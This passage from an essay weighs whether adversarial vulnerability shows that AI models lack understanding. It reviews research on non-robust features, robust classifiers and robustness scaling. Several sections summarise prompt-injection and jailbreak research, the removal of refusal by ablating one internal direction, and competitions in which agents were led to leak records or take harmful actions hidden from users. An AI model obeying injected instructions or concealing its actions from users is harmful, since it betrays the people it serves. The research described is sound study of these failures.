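Supporters of the capability view therefore still have to explain how a system that understands its subject could fail under attack. They usually answer that the system has the competence but doesn't always show it in its performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous in the 1960s. For example, people who know the grammar of their language well still garble sentences when they are tired or distracted.

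In 1960, the psychologists Jean Berko and Roger Brown described a child who called his toy fish a "fis". When an adult copied him and said "fis", the child objected, and he was satisfied only when the adult said "fish". He couldn't pronounce the word, but his objections showed that he knew how it should sound.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied this to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, arguing that people and machines often take what looks like the same test under very different conditions. For example, some pictures look like meaningless patterns to people, yet an image classifier confidently names an object in them. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. In an earlier experiment, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a choice of labels too and asked them to guess which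 one the machine had picked. The participants did much better than chance. Conditions are also unequal in attacks, because nobody can inspect all the connections in a person's brain or try thousands of inputs on a copy of that person.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks critics also have too flattering a picture of people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), he describes a bias toward judging machines against an exaggerated view of how well people think. Critics blame neural networks for being brittle or taking shortcuts, but don't mention similar failings in people.

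Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, distinguish two mistakes. The first is to assume that a language model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The second is to dismiss a model's success because it used a method people don't use. The first mistake matters more here. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model may have the ability but fail because the test requires an extra skill, because the model has too little room to write out its reasoning, or because one process inside the model interferes with another.

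They illustrate interference with a small network that learned to add numbers as we add hours on a clock, where nine plus five is two. Partway through training, the network had already developed a general method for adding, but it did badly on sums it hadn't seen because memorised answers interfered. When researchers removed the activity that didn't belong to the general method, the network did better on new sums.

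### When the defence works

The clock network is an example of a convincing defence. The researchers identified a particular obstacle, had evidence for it besides the wrong answers, and removed it without teaching the network anything. The ability then appeared on new cases. Retraining a model on the inputs that fooled it is much less convincing, because the training may have supplied the missing ability.

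Some defences fail this test. If KataGo misjudged rings only because it searched too little, enough extra search should have prevented the mistake, but it didn't.

Without such a test, people can use the defence to excuse any failure. Someone could claim that a calculator which displays random digits really knows arithmetic but suffers from constant interference. Nothing the calculator did would refute this, and the claim would not help us predict what it will display next. The sceptics' view risks becoming untestable too if they call every success a shortcut, however novel the problem. Both sides need to say in advance what result would change their minds.

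Attacks make the defence harder to sustain, because opponents keep looking for new obstacles. If one weakness explains many successful attacks, and removing it stops them all, the competence was probably there. But if defenders need a new excuse for each attack, it is hard to say what the supposed competence consists of.

### Which attacks test understanding

Robustness researchers count very different events as failures. A classifier may mislabel an easy picture, and a language model may get a mathematics problem wrong after someone adds irrelevant text. A model may also obey an outsider's instruction, or give help that its developers trained it to refuse. The first two failures are mistakes about the picture or the problem, but the other two may happen without any mistake of that kind.

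A wrong label is direct evidence about how well a model grasps what a picture shows. Labelling is the task, the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and the altered picture still shows the same thing. Anyone who defends the model's understanding then has to argue that something went wrong between the pixels and the concept, which is possible, but somebody has to find the fault.

Prompt injection, by contrast, works only if the model can understand the text containing the attack. To carry out an instruction hidden in an email, a model has to read it, work out what to do and often complete several steps with software tools. The model fails by treating the instruction as if it came from someone with the authority to give it.

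The model may still have misunderstood the situation by failing to recognise that the text came from an outsider. We can test this by asking it who wrote the instruction and whether the user would want it carried out. If it answers correctly and follows the instruction anyway, the problem is its priorities. If it attributes the instruction to the user, it has misunderstood, though perhaps only as an employee might when fooled by a well-forged memo.

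Some evidence suggests that models' priorities are a large part of the problem. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank its developers' instructions above those of users, and both above text from outside sources. The model became much harder to hijack, even by kinds of attack absent from its training, and its ordinary abilities barely changed. It had learned whose instructions to put first, but it probably hadn't learned to read any better.

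We can learn even less about comprehension from jailbreaks. A model that gives detailed and accurate help with something forbidden has shown that it understood the request and knows the subject. Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) found in *Jailbroken* that some attacks worked on a more capable model but not on a weaker one, because only the more capable model could understand the disguised request.

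Refusal also seems to be partly separate from the rest of a model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi, Oscar Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. When they removed this pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and their other abilities changed little. If refusal depended on a deep grasp of why a request is harmful, we might expect its removal to do more damage.

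A sceptic could object that someone who understood why certain help is dangerous would still refuse when the request was disguised, so perhaps the models have learned to refuse without understanding why. This is plausible for some jailbreaks, particularly those where the model fails to notice that the disguised request is harmful. The conclusion doesn't follow for other jailbreaks, because people often understand exactly why they shouldn't do something and do it anyway. A model that correctly describes a request as dangerous and still helps may be more like them than like someone who doesn't understand the danger.

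So a high attack success rate can mean quite different things. When attackers get a deployed model to leak data or give forbidden help, that is a serious security problem but only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand what it reads.

### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

Adding irrelevant text to a mathematics problem is a better test of understanding. Working out which facts matter is part of understanding a problem, and the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. These attacks also target mathematics, where the capability view has its best evidence.

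Freda Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school arithmetic problems. The language models of the time did much worse on the altered versions, but they improved when the researchers told them to ignore irrelevant information. This result supports the competence defence because the instruction didn't say which sentence was irrelevant or how to solve the problems.

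Iman Mirzadeh, Keivan Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) got a less encouraging result in *GSM-Symbolic*. They gave models word problems containing statements that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis over several days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, one of the strongest models in the study. Showing a model several solved examples with similar distractions didn't fix this. It looks as though these models had learned to use whatever numbers a word problem contains and couldn't easily stop.

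Children do this too. In a French study from 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 combined the numbers and gave an age. Buckner's warning about flattering views of people applies here, but the example is only a weak defence of the models. The children could add, but they had stopped asking whether the question made sense, which worried their teachers and is a real gap in understanding.

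The attack by Rajeev and colleagues, which included the sentence about sleeping cats, was more deliberate. They searched for additions that caused errors in DeepSeek V3 because it was cheaper to run. Only about a fifth of the altered problems that fooled V3 also fooled the stronger DeepSeek R1. If we exclude those whose meaning had changed, at most about one in eight was a genuine adversarial example for R1.

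Of the three fixed sentences also tested, one was general advice, one was the fact about cats, and one suggested a wrong number as a possible answer. The suggested number did the most harm, which isn't surprising, because a hint in a question is often meant to help. The additions also made the models write longer answers, sometimes more than twice as long, even when the final answer was correct.

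R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% with these sentences, but repeated attempts alone could explain nearly all of the rise. Reasoning models give somewhat different solutions each time, and R1 had three chances to fail on each problem. A model with a 1.5% chance of error on a single attempt would make at least one error in three independent attempts 4.4% of the time, even with no distraction. A fair comparison therefore has to allow as many attempts at the original problem as at the altered ones. The search on V3 has a similar weakness, because some errors would have turned up by chance over so many revisions of each problem.

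All these models are also older than the results that the capability view relies on. R1 came out in January 2025, and six months later the best score on Tier 4 was only 6.3%. R1's errors therefore can't show that a model which solves nearly all of Tier 4 is easy to distract. To test that, researchers would have to attack the newer model with distractions fitted to it, and give it an equal number of attempts at the unaltered problems. If the errors disappeared when the model was told to ignore irrelevant material, that would support the competence defence. If new distractions kept working despite the instruction, a sceptic could fairly say that the model finds proofs without reliably understanding the problems.

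## The case that models grasp real patterns that people do not see

On the different-features view, a model that fails on an adversarial example may be responding correctly to a real pattern in the data. People don't notice the pattern, so when an attacker changes it, the picture looks the same to them and the model's new label seems ridiculous. Sceptics and supporters of the capability view usually treat such failures as a fault in the model, though they disagree about how much the failures matter.

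Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave this view its current form in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They point out that developers usually train a classifier only to get as many labels right as possible. That goal does not favour features people recognise, such as ears and tails, over other patterns that predict the label equally well, so a network will use any pattern that helps it predict the label.

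### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function h that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, cats (y = 1) and dogs (y = −1), and that h averages zero over all the pictures. The feature is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs:

> E[ y · h(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if this stays true when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

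> E[ min over d in S of y · h(x + d) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and not the second.

A pattern can predict the label well and still be easy to reverse, as a hypothetical set of grainy grey pictures shows. Each picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The pixels are on average 0.002 brighter than mid-grey in cat pictures and 0.002 darker in dog pictures. Random grain also shifts each pixel by about 0.1, fifty times as much, so nobody could see the difference. But averaging all the pixels shrinks the effect of the grain to about 0.001, so a program that used only this average would be right about 98% of the time.

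An attacker then darkens every pixel of the cat pictures by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and brightens the dog pictures by the same amount. The program is now wrong 98% of the time. It fails because it relies on a real difference between the two sets of pictures that is small enough to reverse, not because it has memorised anything or made a mistake in arithmetic.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

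To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They then chose a target class for each training picture, altered the picture very slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that anyone would recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

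To a person, the new training set would look mislabeled, but the fresh network scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues got similar results with Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes.

| What the network trained on | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
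| Altered pictures, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the strongest evidence, although its numbers are the lowest. With fixed targets, every dog might get the label "cat" and every ship the label "dog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would call an ordinary dog a cat, and would get almost everything wrong. Only the attacker's changes to the ships could teach it to call a dog a dog. Those changes could help on the test only if ordinary photographs of dogs contain something similar. Since the network got 43.7% of the test pictures right, the changes must carry real information about the classes.

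The result would also explain why one altered picture often fools several networks. Networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar non-robust features, so changing those features affects all of them. When Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs, the designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

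### What the objections leave standing

The online journal Distill invited comments from other researchers and published them with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but replicated the relabelling experiment. After that, the argument was mostly about what the result meant.

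Goh suspected that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), he trained a simple classifier on the relabelled pictures using only features he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so visible features account for a good part of that result. With fixed targets it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so visible features don't explain the fixed-target result.

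Eric Wallace suggested instead that what the first network learned from correct labels might reach the second through the labels it assigns, whether or not anyone alters the pictures. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), he trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and relabelled the training pictures with its answers. He kept only the 18,768 pictures it had got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures got 49.7% of the ordinary test pictures right.

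This result conflicts less with the different-features view than it seems to. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply, argues that the second network learns features from the first. If the first network labels a horse on a green background as a frog, the second learns to associate green with frogs, an association that often holds. If the features were useless on ordinary pictures, the second network would have gained nothing by learning them.

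Nakkiran went further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), looking for alterations that would fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. These fooled the chosen network more than 98% of the time but a newly trained one less than 2% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network got under 3% of ordinary pictures right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels. With the usual kind of alteration, the figure was 24% or 33%, depending on how he measured the size of the change.

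Some adversarial examples are faults peculiar to one network. Nakkiran produced such faults in a task that offered no useful non-robust features. He trained a network to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the training labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands very large changes to the pictures. The network learned a more complicated rule to fit the wrong labels, and changes 90 times smaller made it misclassify almost every test picture.

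Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept all this and say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. Nakkiran's pictures are even evidence for them against Wallace. A trained network had labelled those pictures too, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, so a trained network's labels aren't enough on their own. Another possible source of faults is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons and the features interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes this as a rival explanation. The relabelling experiment doesn't rule out interference as one cause among several, but interference alone wouldn't explain why the alterations help a new network to recognise ordinary pictures.

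The most serious challenge came four years later, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2023). They argue that a really useful feature should help a network however it learns, not only when it learns from labels. To test this, they made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One method used labels, and the other three had the network match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify pictures using what each network had learned, and divided that by the accuracy obtained with ordinary pictures.

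On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the ordinary accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features kept as little as 31%, although they were nearly as good as robust features when the network learned from labels. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

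This shows that the features are much less versatile than visible ones, but not that they are unreal. A network that fills in missing patches does well by getting the main shapes and colours right. A very faint pattern adds almost nothing to its score, even if the pattern predicts the label well, so the network may not learn it. Li and colleagues also assume that a real feature should help under every method, which is a demanding requirement. Still, their work makes it harder to conclude that a network has discovered something about dogs just because a pattern predicts the label.

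### Green, grue and lens flares

Cameron Buckner, who warned against judging machines by too flattering a picture of people, had already taken up that problem in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). He connects it to what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after that date. The riddle is why we trust one and not the other.

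We can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched in how we classify things. The philosopher W. V. Quine added that evolution gave us our sense of which things are alike, favouring similarities that helped our ancestors survive. That is a reason to trust our categories, but it doesn't show that others would fail. Buckner suggests that neural networks may have started from different ones.

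Non-robust features are as unnatural to us as "grue", but they have been more useful for prediction. Nobody has ever used "grue" to successfully predict anything that they couldn't have predicted with "green". In the relabelling experiment, the network used non-robust features to correctly predict the labels of photographs it had never seen.

Buckner doesn't think successful prediction settles whether a pattern is real, because the pattern may be an artefact. An artefact comes partly from the process of observing, but unlike random noise it can be very informative. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, though there was no glowing disc in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where the flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a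 sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

Some real features are invisible to us. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks drab to people. These contrasts may determine which mate a bird chooses, so it would be wrong to call them artefacts just because we can't see them.

To tell the two apart, Buckner proposes finding out how a feature arises, checking whether quite different methods also detect it, and seeing what happens when somebody intervenes on it. For example, medicine that stopped the aura wouldn't change the trees. Li and colleagues in effect carried out the second check, with a mixed result. The features survive a change of network design but mostly not a change of training method, which is roughly what one would expect if learning from labels helps to produce them.

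Intervention is harder with photographs, because editing a picture never changes the animal, whether we edit an invisible texture or the ears. We would have to change what was in front of the camera. A pattern that changes when we clip a dog's coat carries information about dogs, but one that changes when we switch cameras may only carry information about cameras. Suppose most of the cat owners in a collection used phones and most of the dog owners had better equipment. A network could learn this difference, which is a real fact about the photographers, and do well on new pictures from the same collection without learning anything about cats.

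A network's reliance on a pattern that people can't see can count as knowledge of the world if the pattern comes from the things the network is supposed to classify and remains predictive when the equipment and the dataset change. It doesn't matter that people can't see the pattern, just as a doctor's diagnosis is no worse for depending on X-rays. Ilyas and colleagues have shown that the patterns in two standard datasets are predictive, but they haven't shown where the patterns come from, and Buckner is right that their origin matters.

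Even a pattern that passed every check wouldn't make the model's answer correct after an attack. The altered panda may contain something that normally goes with gibbons, but it is still a picture of a panda. The classifier correctly detects the pattern but doesn't allow for the possibility that someone added it. Garrido-Merchán and Blanco took the panda to show that the classifier had learned only spurious correlations. That was probably too harsh, since the correlations may well hold for ordinary photographs. Their claim that the classifier didn't know what it is to be a panda is better supported.

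The view also fits some failures much better than others. DeepSeek V3's mistake about coin flips looks more like a bug, or a distraction, because it is hard to think of any real pattern that links a sentence about sleeping cats to the answer 7/32. The evidence for useful non-robust features in this debate comes from image classifiers, and it does not show that every attack on a language model exploits something similar.

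### Do robust networks see what people see?

If ordinary networks make mistakes because they use patterns that people can't see, adversarial training should push them towards patterns that people can see. It discourages them from relying on features that an attacker can easily reverse. We might then expect a robust network to have something closer to human concepts.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides good evidence that models grasp real patterns that people do not see. The researchers altered photographs to change a network's answer, then showed each one to people for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. People's answers hardly changed when an ordinary network guided the alterations, but when an adversarially trained network guided them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the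 original animal at the largest alteration size in the main test. When the researchers aimed the alterations at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

These changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, and random changes of the same size don't affect people's answers. But spread evenly, they would come to about 20 brightness steps per pixel on the scale from 0 to 255, while attacks on small pictures are commonly limited to 8. Many of the altered pictures had presumably begun to look like the new animal, so the right answer had arguably changed and they weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. The result is interesting because what the robust network treated as a sign of a bird was often a sign of a bird to people as well, though people typically needed a change about twice as large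 as a comparable network did before their answers shifted as much.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test. They took four of the most robust image classifiers and searched for pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. An image generator produced candidates, and the search adjusted them until, for example, one classifier labelled the picture a lion and the other labelled it a race car. This gave 1,008 pictures, covering every pairing of the four classifiers and eight kinds of object. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

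Each classifier predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss, at 48.6% to 51.3%, on the pictures built to make it disagree with another model. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures weren't just too strange to judge. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to 50%.

The researchers selected pictures on which the two classifiers being compared gave opposite answers, so each person's choice had to match exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers was bound to be 50%. The experiment could have shown that one classifier was closer to people than the others, but it didn't. In simulations where people's choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. No classifier came close to this with real people.

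The same four classifiers did much better on pictures that weren't aimed at them, matching people's choices 64.6% to 72.0% of the time when the search had set two other models against each other. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures, and these scored between 60.7% and 73.2%. Using classifiers that weren't targeted makes the comparison with people fairer, because nobody can target people in the same way. Even so, the 17 classifiers agreed with individual participants only 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people than the less robust ones.

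Generated pictures chosen to divide robust classifiers are unusual, and the gap may well be smaller on ordinary photographs, but it isn't confined to such pictures. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the mistakes that people and many kinds of model make on blurred, faded and otherwise distorted photographs. Models that learn from pictures and text together were the most consistently human-like, but no model's mistakes matched people's as closely as people's mistakes matched each other's.

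Gaziv and colleagues' result is compatible with all this. They started from what a robust network treats as a bird and found that people often agreed, which requires only that the network and people share some important patterns. Reznik and colleagues looked for cases where robust networks disagree with each other, so people could agree with only one of them. They also used classifiers trained to resist changes with a limit on each pixel, while Gaziv and colleagues mostly used networks trained with a limit on the total change and found that networks trained with the per-pixel limit were much less effective at steering people.

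Robustness also needn't bring human categories with it. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer the same within a small neighbourhood of each training picture. It doesn't directly determine the network's answers in the vast space between those neighbourhoods, where the network still has to draw the line between a frog and a bird. A classifier could therefore resist every change in S and still draw that line in a place that would surprise any human being. Even if attackers can no longer fool a model, a sceptic who wants to know whether it shares our concept of a bird will have to test that separately.

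## Whether more capable models are harder to attack

The sceptics' argument depends on worst-case robustness lagging behind capability. If more capable models were reliably harder to fool, the gap would close as models became more capable, and it would be a poor reason to doubt that capability brings understanding.

It is hard to tell whether more capable models are harder to attack, because developers change many things at once. A newer model is usually larger, learns from more data and reasons for longer, and its developers have usually also trained it to resist attacks. If it resists them better, the reason may be that training and not the model's general abilities. The answer also depends a good deal on which stand-in for capability researchers use, such as accuracy on ordinary inputs, number of parameters, scores on difficult exams or time spent reasoning.

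### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

Image classifiers have the longest record of being tested against attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by their accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual limit of changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. One entry, a network that wasn't trained to resist attacks, classifies 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. Three other entries, whose designers tried to defend them, score above 90% on ordinary pictures and below 2% on attacked ones.

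The best ordinary classifiers had reached 99.4% accuracy by 2019, as Bunzel records in *VanillaBench* (2026). The best robust accuracy that year was about 60%, from a network built to resist attacks. Defence research raised that figure to 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024, with the model from Bartoldson and colleagues. That was still the best result on the leaderboard in April 2026. A modified version of the same network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%.

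Making a classifier resist attacks also tends to make it less accurate on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 98 attack-resistant CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones and found that their accuracy on unaltered pictures was on average 12 percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. If accuracy and robustness both simply followed from a better grasp of pictures, training for robustness shouldn't lower accuracy so much. But both can improve together. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained gets 87% of ordinary pictures right, and the current leader gets almost 94% right while also being far more robust.

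Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether sheer scale would solve the problem. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted a formula to the loss, a score that combined errors on ordinary and attacked pictures. For training pictures of perfect quality, the formula is

> loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

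where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and the other symbols are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow. E doesn't, so it is the loss that would remain however much anyone spent.

When converted into accuracy, the formula's predictions show robustness leveling off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is roughly a billion times what their best model needed, and would occupy 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 for 3,000 years. The exact number is unreliable because it extends a curve far beyond the data and assumes that training methods don't improve. But it suggests that scale alone wouldn't have closed the gap with the methods of 2024.

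To investigate why the predicted ceiling is 90% rather than 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model had got wrong. The three people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they had got all the other pictures right, their average over the full set of 10,000 would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most human viewers made the same mistake as the network.

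The invalid pictures explain the ceiling better than they explain the model's shortfall. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79%, but the estimate for people rises to 96%. The comparison is rough, because the only viewers were three members of the research team and the attacks were aimed at the network, not at people. Still, a 17-point gap is too large for bad labels to explain.

### Larger vision models and unoptimised attacks

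Scale appears to help much more when nobody tailors the attack to the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered the test images in six ways, including shifting the colours, overlaying geometric patterns and substituting artistic renderings of the same kind of object.

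A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-percentage-point fall in the average attack success rate. On the fitted line, a model with 25 million parameters fails on about 42% of the pictures it got right before they were altered, and one with a billion parameters fails on about 21%. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of only 3.2 points, and most of that may be due to model size, because large models usually train on large datasets. When the researchers separated the two effects, data accounted for less than half a point.

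The choice of data seems to matter more than the amount. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and failed on 10.3% of altered pictures. Two models that trained on about 155 times as many pictures did slightly worse.

These are black-box tests. Zimmerli and colleagues drew the colour changes at random rather than searching for the change that would do most damage to each picture, and they leave attacks that use a model's internal calculations to future work. Their results therefore have more to do with distribution shift than with deliberate attacks.

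The improvement is still real, and it is relevant to understanding because someone who knows what a fox looks like can recognise it through a pattern of coloured squares. Larger models are better at this than smaller ones, but not as good as people. Six human participants stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern. With that pattern, the best models tested misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

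Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained an older network, ResNet-50, on patterned pictures. It came close to human performance, and the training worked on patterns of new shapes but not on new colour schemes. KataGo's developers got a similar result when they trained it on rings.

### Language models of different sizes

Language models allow a cleaner comparison because some developers release families of models that differ mainly in size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

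Howe and colleagues trained each model on 20,000 examples of a classification task, such as spotting spam. An attacker then tried adding short strings to the end of each text to find one that changed the model's answer. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right beforehand, because otherwise a weak model's ordinary mistakes would have looked like a lack of robustness.

They ran six such tasks. These three, from the Pythia models before any adversarial training, show how much the results varied.

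| Task | Ordinary accuracy, smallest model | Ordinary accuracy, largest model | Attack success as models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Is the first word longer than the second? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No apparent improvement |

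The accuracies are the lowest that Howe and colleagues obtained in repeated runs. They used attacks of different strength on different tasks, so only the trends, not the accuracy levels, are comparable across tasks.

Ordinary accuracy barely varied with size on several of the tasks. The largest Pythia model was only slightly better than the smallest at spotting spam, and the two were equally good at comparing two passwords. For these tasks, size reflects general capability rather than skill at the task itself. The spam result shows that broader abilities don't automatically protect a model on a task that a tiny model already does well, but it can't show whether getting better at spotting spam would make a model harder to fool.

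The film reviews and the word lengths are more informative about mastery, because the larger model did improve at both, making about two-thirds fewer ordinary errors on each than the smallest. Yet it became far harder to fool about films and apparently no harder to fool about word lengths. The word-length result seems to count against the idea that robustness comes with mastery, because adding text at the end of a prompt can't change the right answer, which depends only on which of the first two words is longer.

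One possible reason for the difference is that a film review contains many signs of the writer's opinion. A larger model may draw on more of them, so a few stray words at the end affect its answer less. A task that compares two words doesn't give the model as many signs to use. Howe and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The results for the Qwen2.5 models were even less clear. Size seemed to improve robustness on film reviews and on judging which of two replies was less harmful, but not on spam. On a seventh task, in which models had to refuse harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. But their developer had already given those versions safety training, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Howe and colleagues think that larger models learn more from each example of such training.

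Attacks succeeded more often as the attacker used more computation, whatever the model's size. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to defeat, a sign that they were more resistant, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers of steps. Each step takes more computation against a larger model because the attacker has to run the model, so a large model can require more computation to attack without being more resistant.

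### Competitions against deployed models

The models in commercial products are far more capable than Pythia, and two large competitions have tested many of them under the same rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents running on 22 models break rules they had been given, such as not revealing a patient's records.

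The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes on every kind of forbidden behaviour. The organisers then tested 19 models with a selection of the successful attacks. After a single attempt, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models did so in nearly all cases.

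The second competition tested prompt injection through emails, web pages and similar material. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two competitions had different rules, so these rates don't show whether models became more robust between them.

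Both teams compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the second competition, attacks succeeded somewhat less often on models with higher scores, but the correlation (−0.31) wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.3).

This result doesn't rule out a relationship. With only 13 models, the data are compatible with any true correlation from about −0.74, which would mean that more capable models were much harder to attack, to 0.29, which would mean they were slightly easier to attack. A study would need around 80 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of −0.31, and there aren't that many leading models to test.

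The first competition produced a similar figure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31. Differences in GPQA scores therefore account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute helped to run the competition and took the figure from its data, so this is the same evidence as the competition's own finding of a weak link.

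Comparisons between particular models give mixed results. Among Anthropic's models in the second competition, robustness rose with capability. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5, the most capable. Anthropic presumably trains its models in similar ways, so this is the best hint in the competition that capability improves robustness. But the comparison covers only three models, and Anthropic may have put more work into defending its best one.

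The pattern does not hold across companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often as attacks on Kimi K2. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as its GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack in the first competition.

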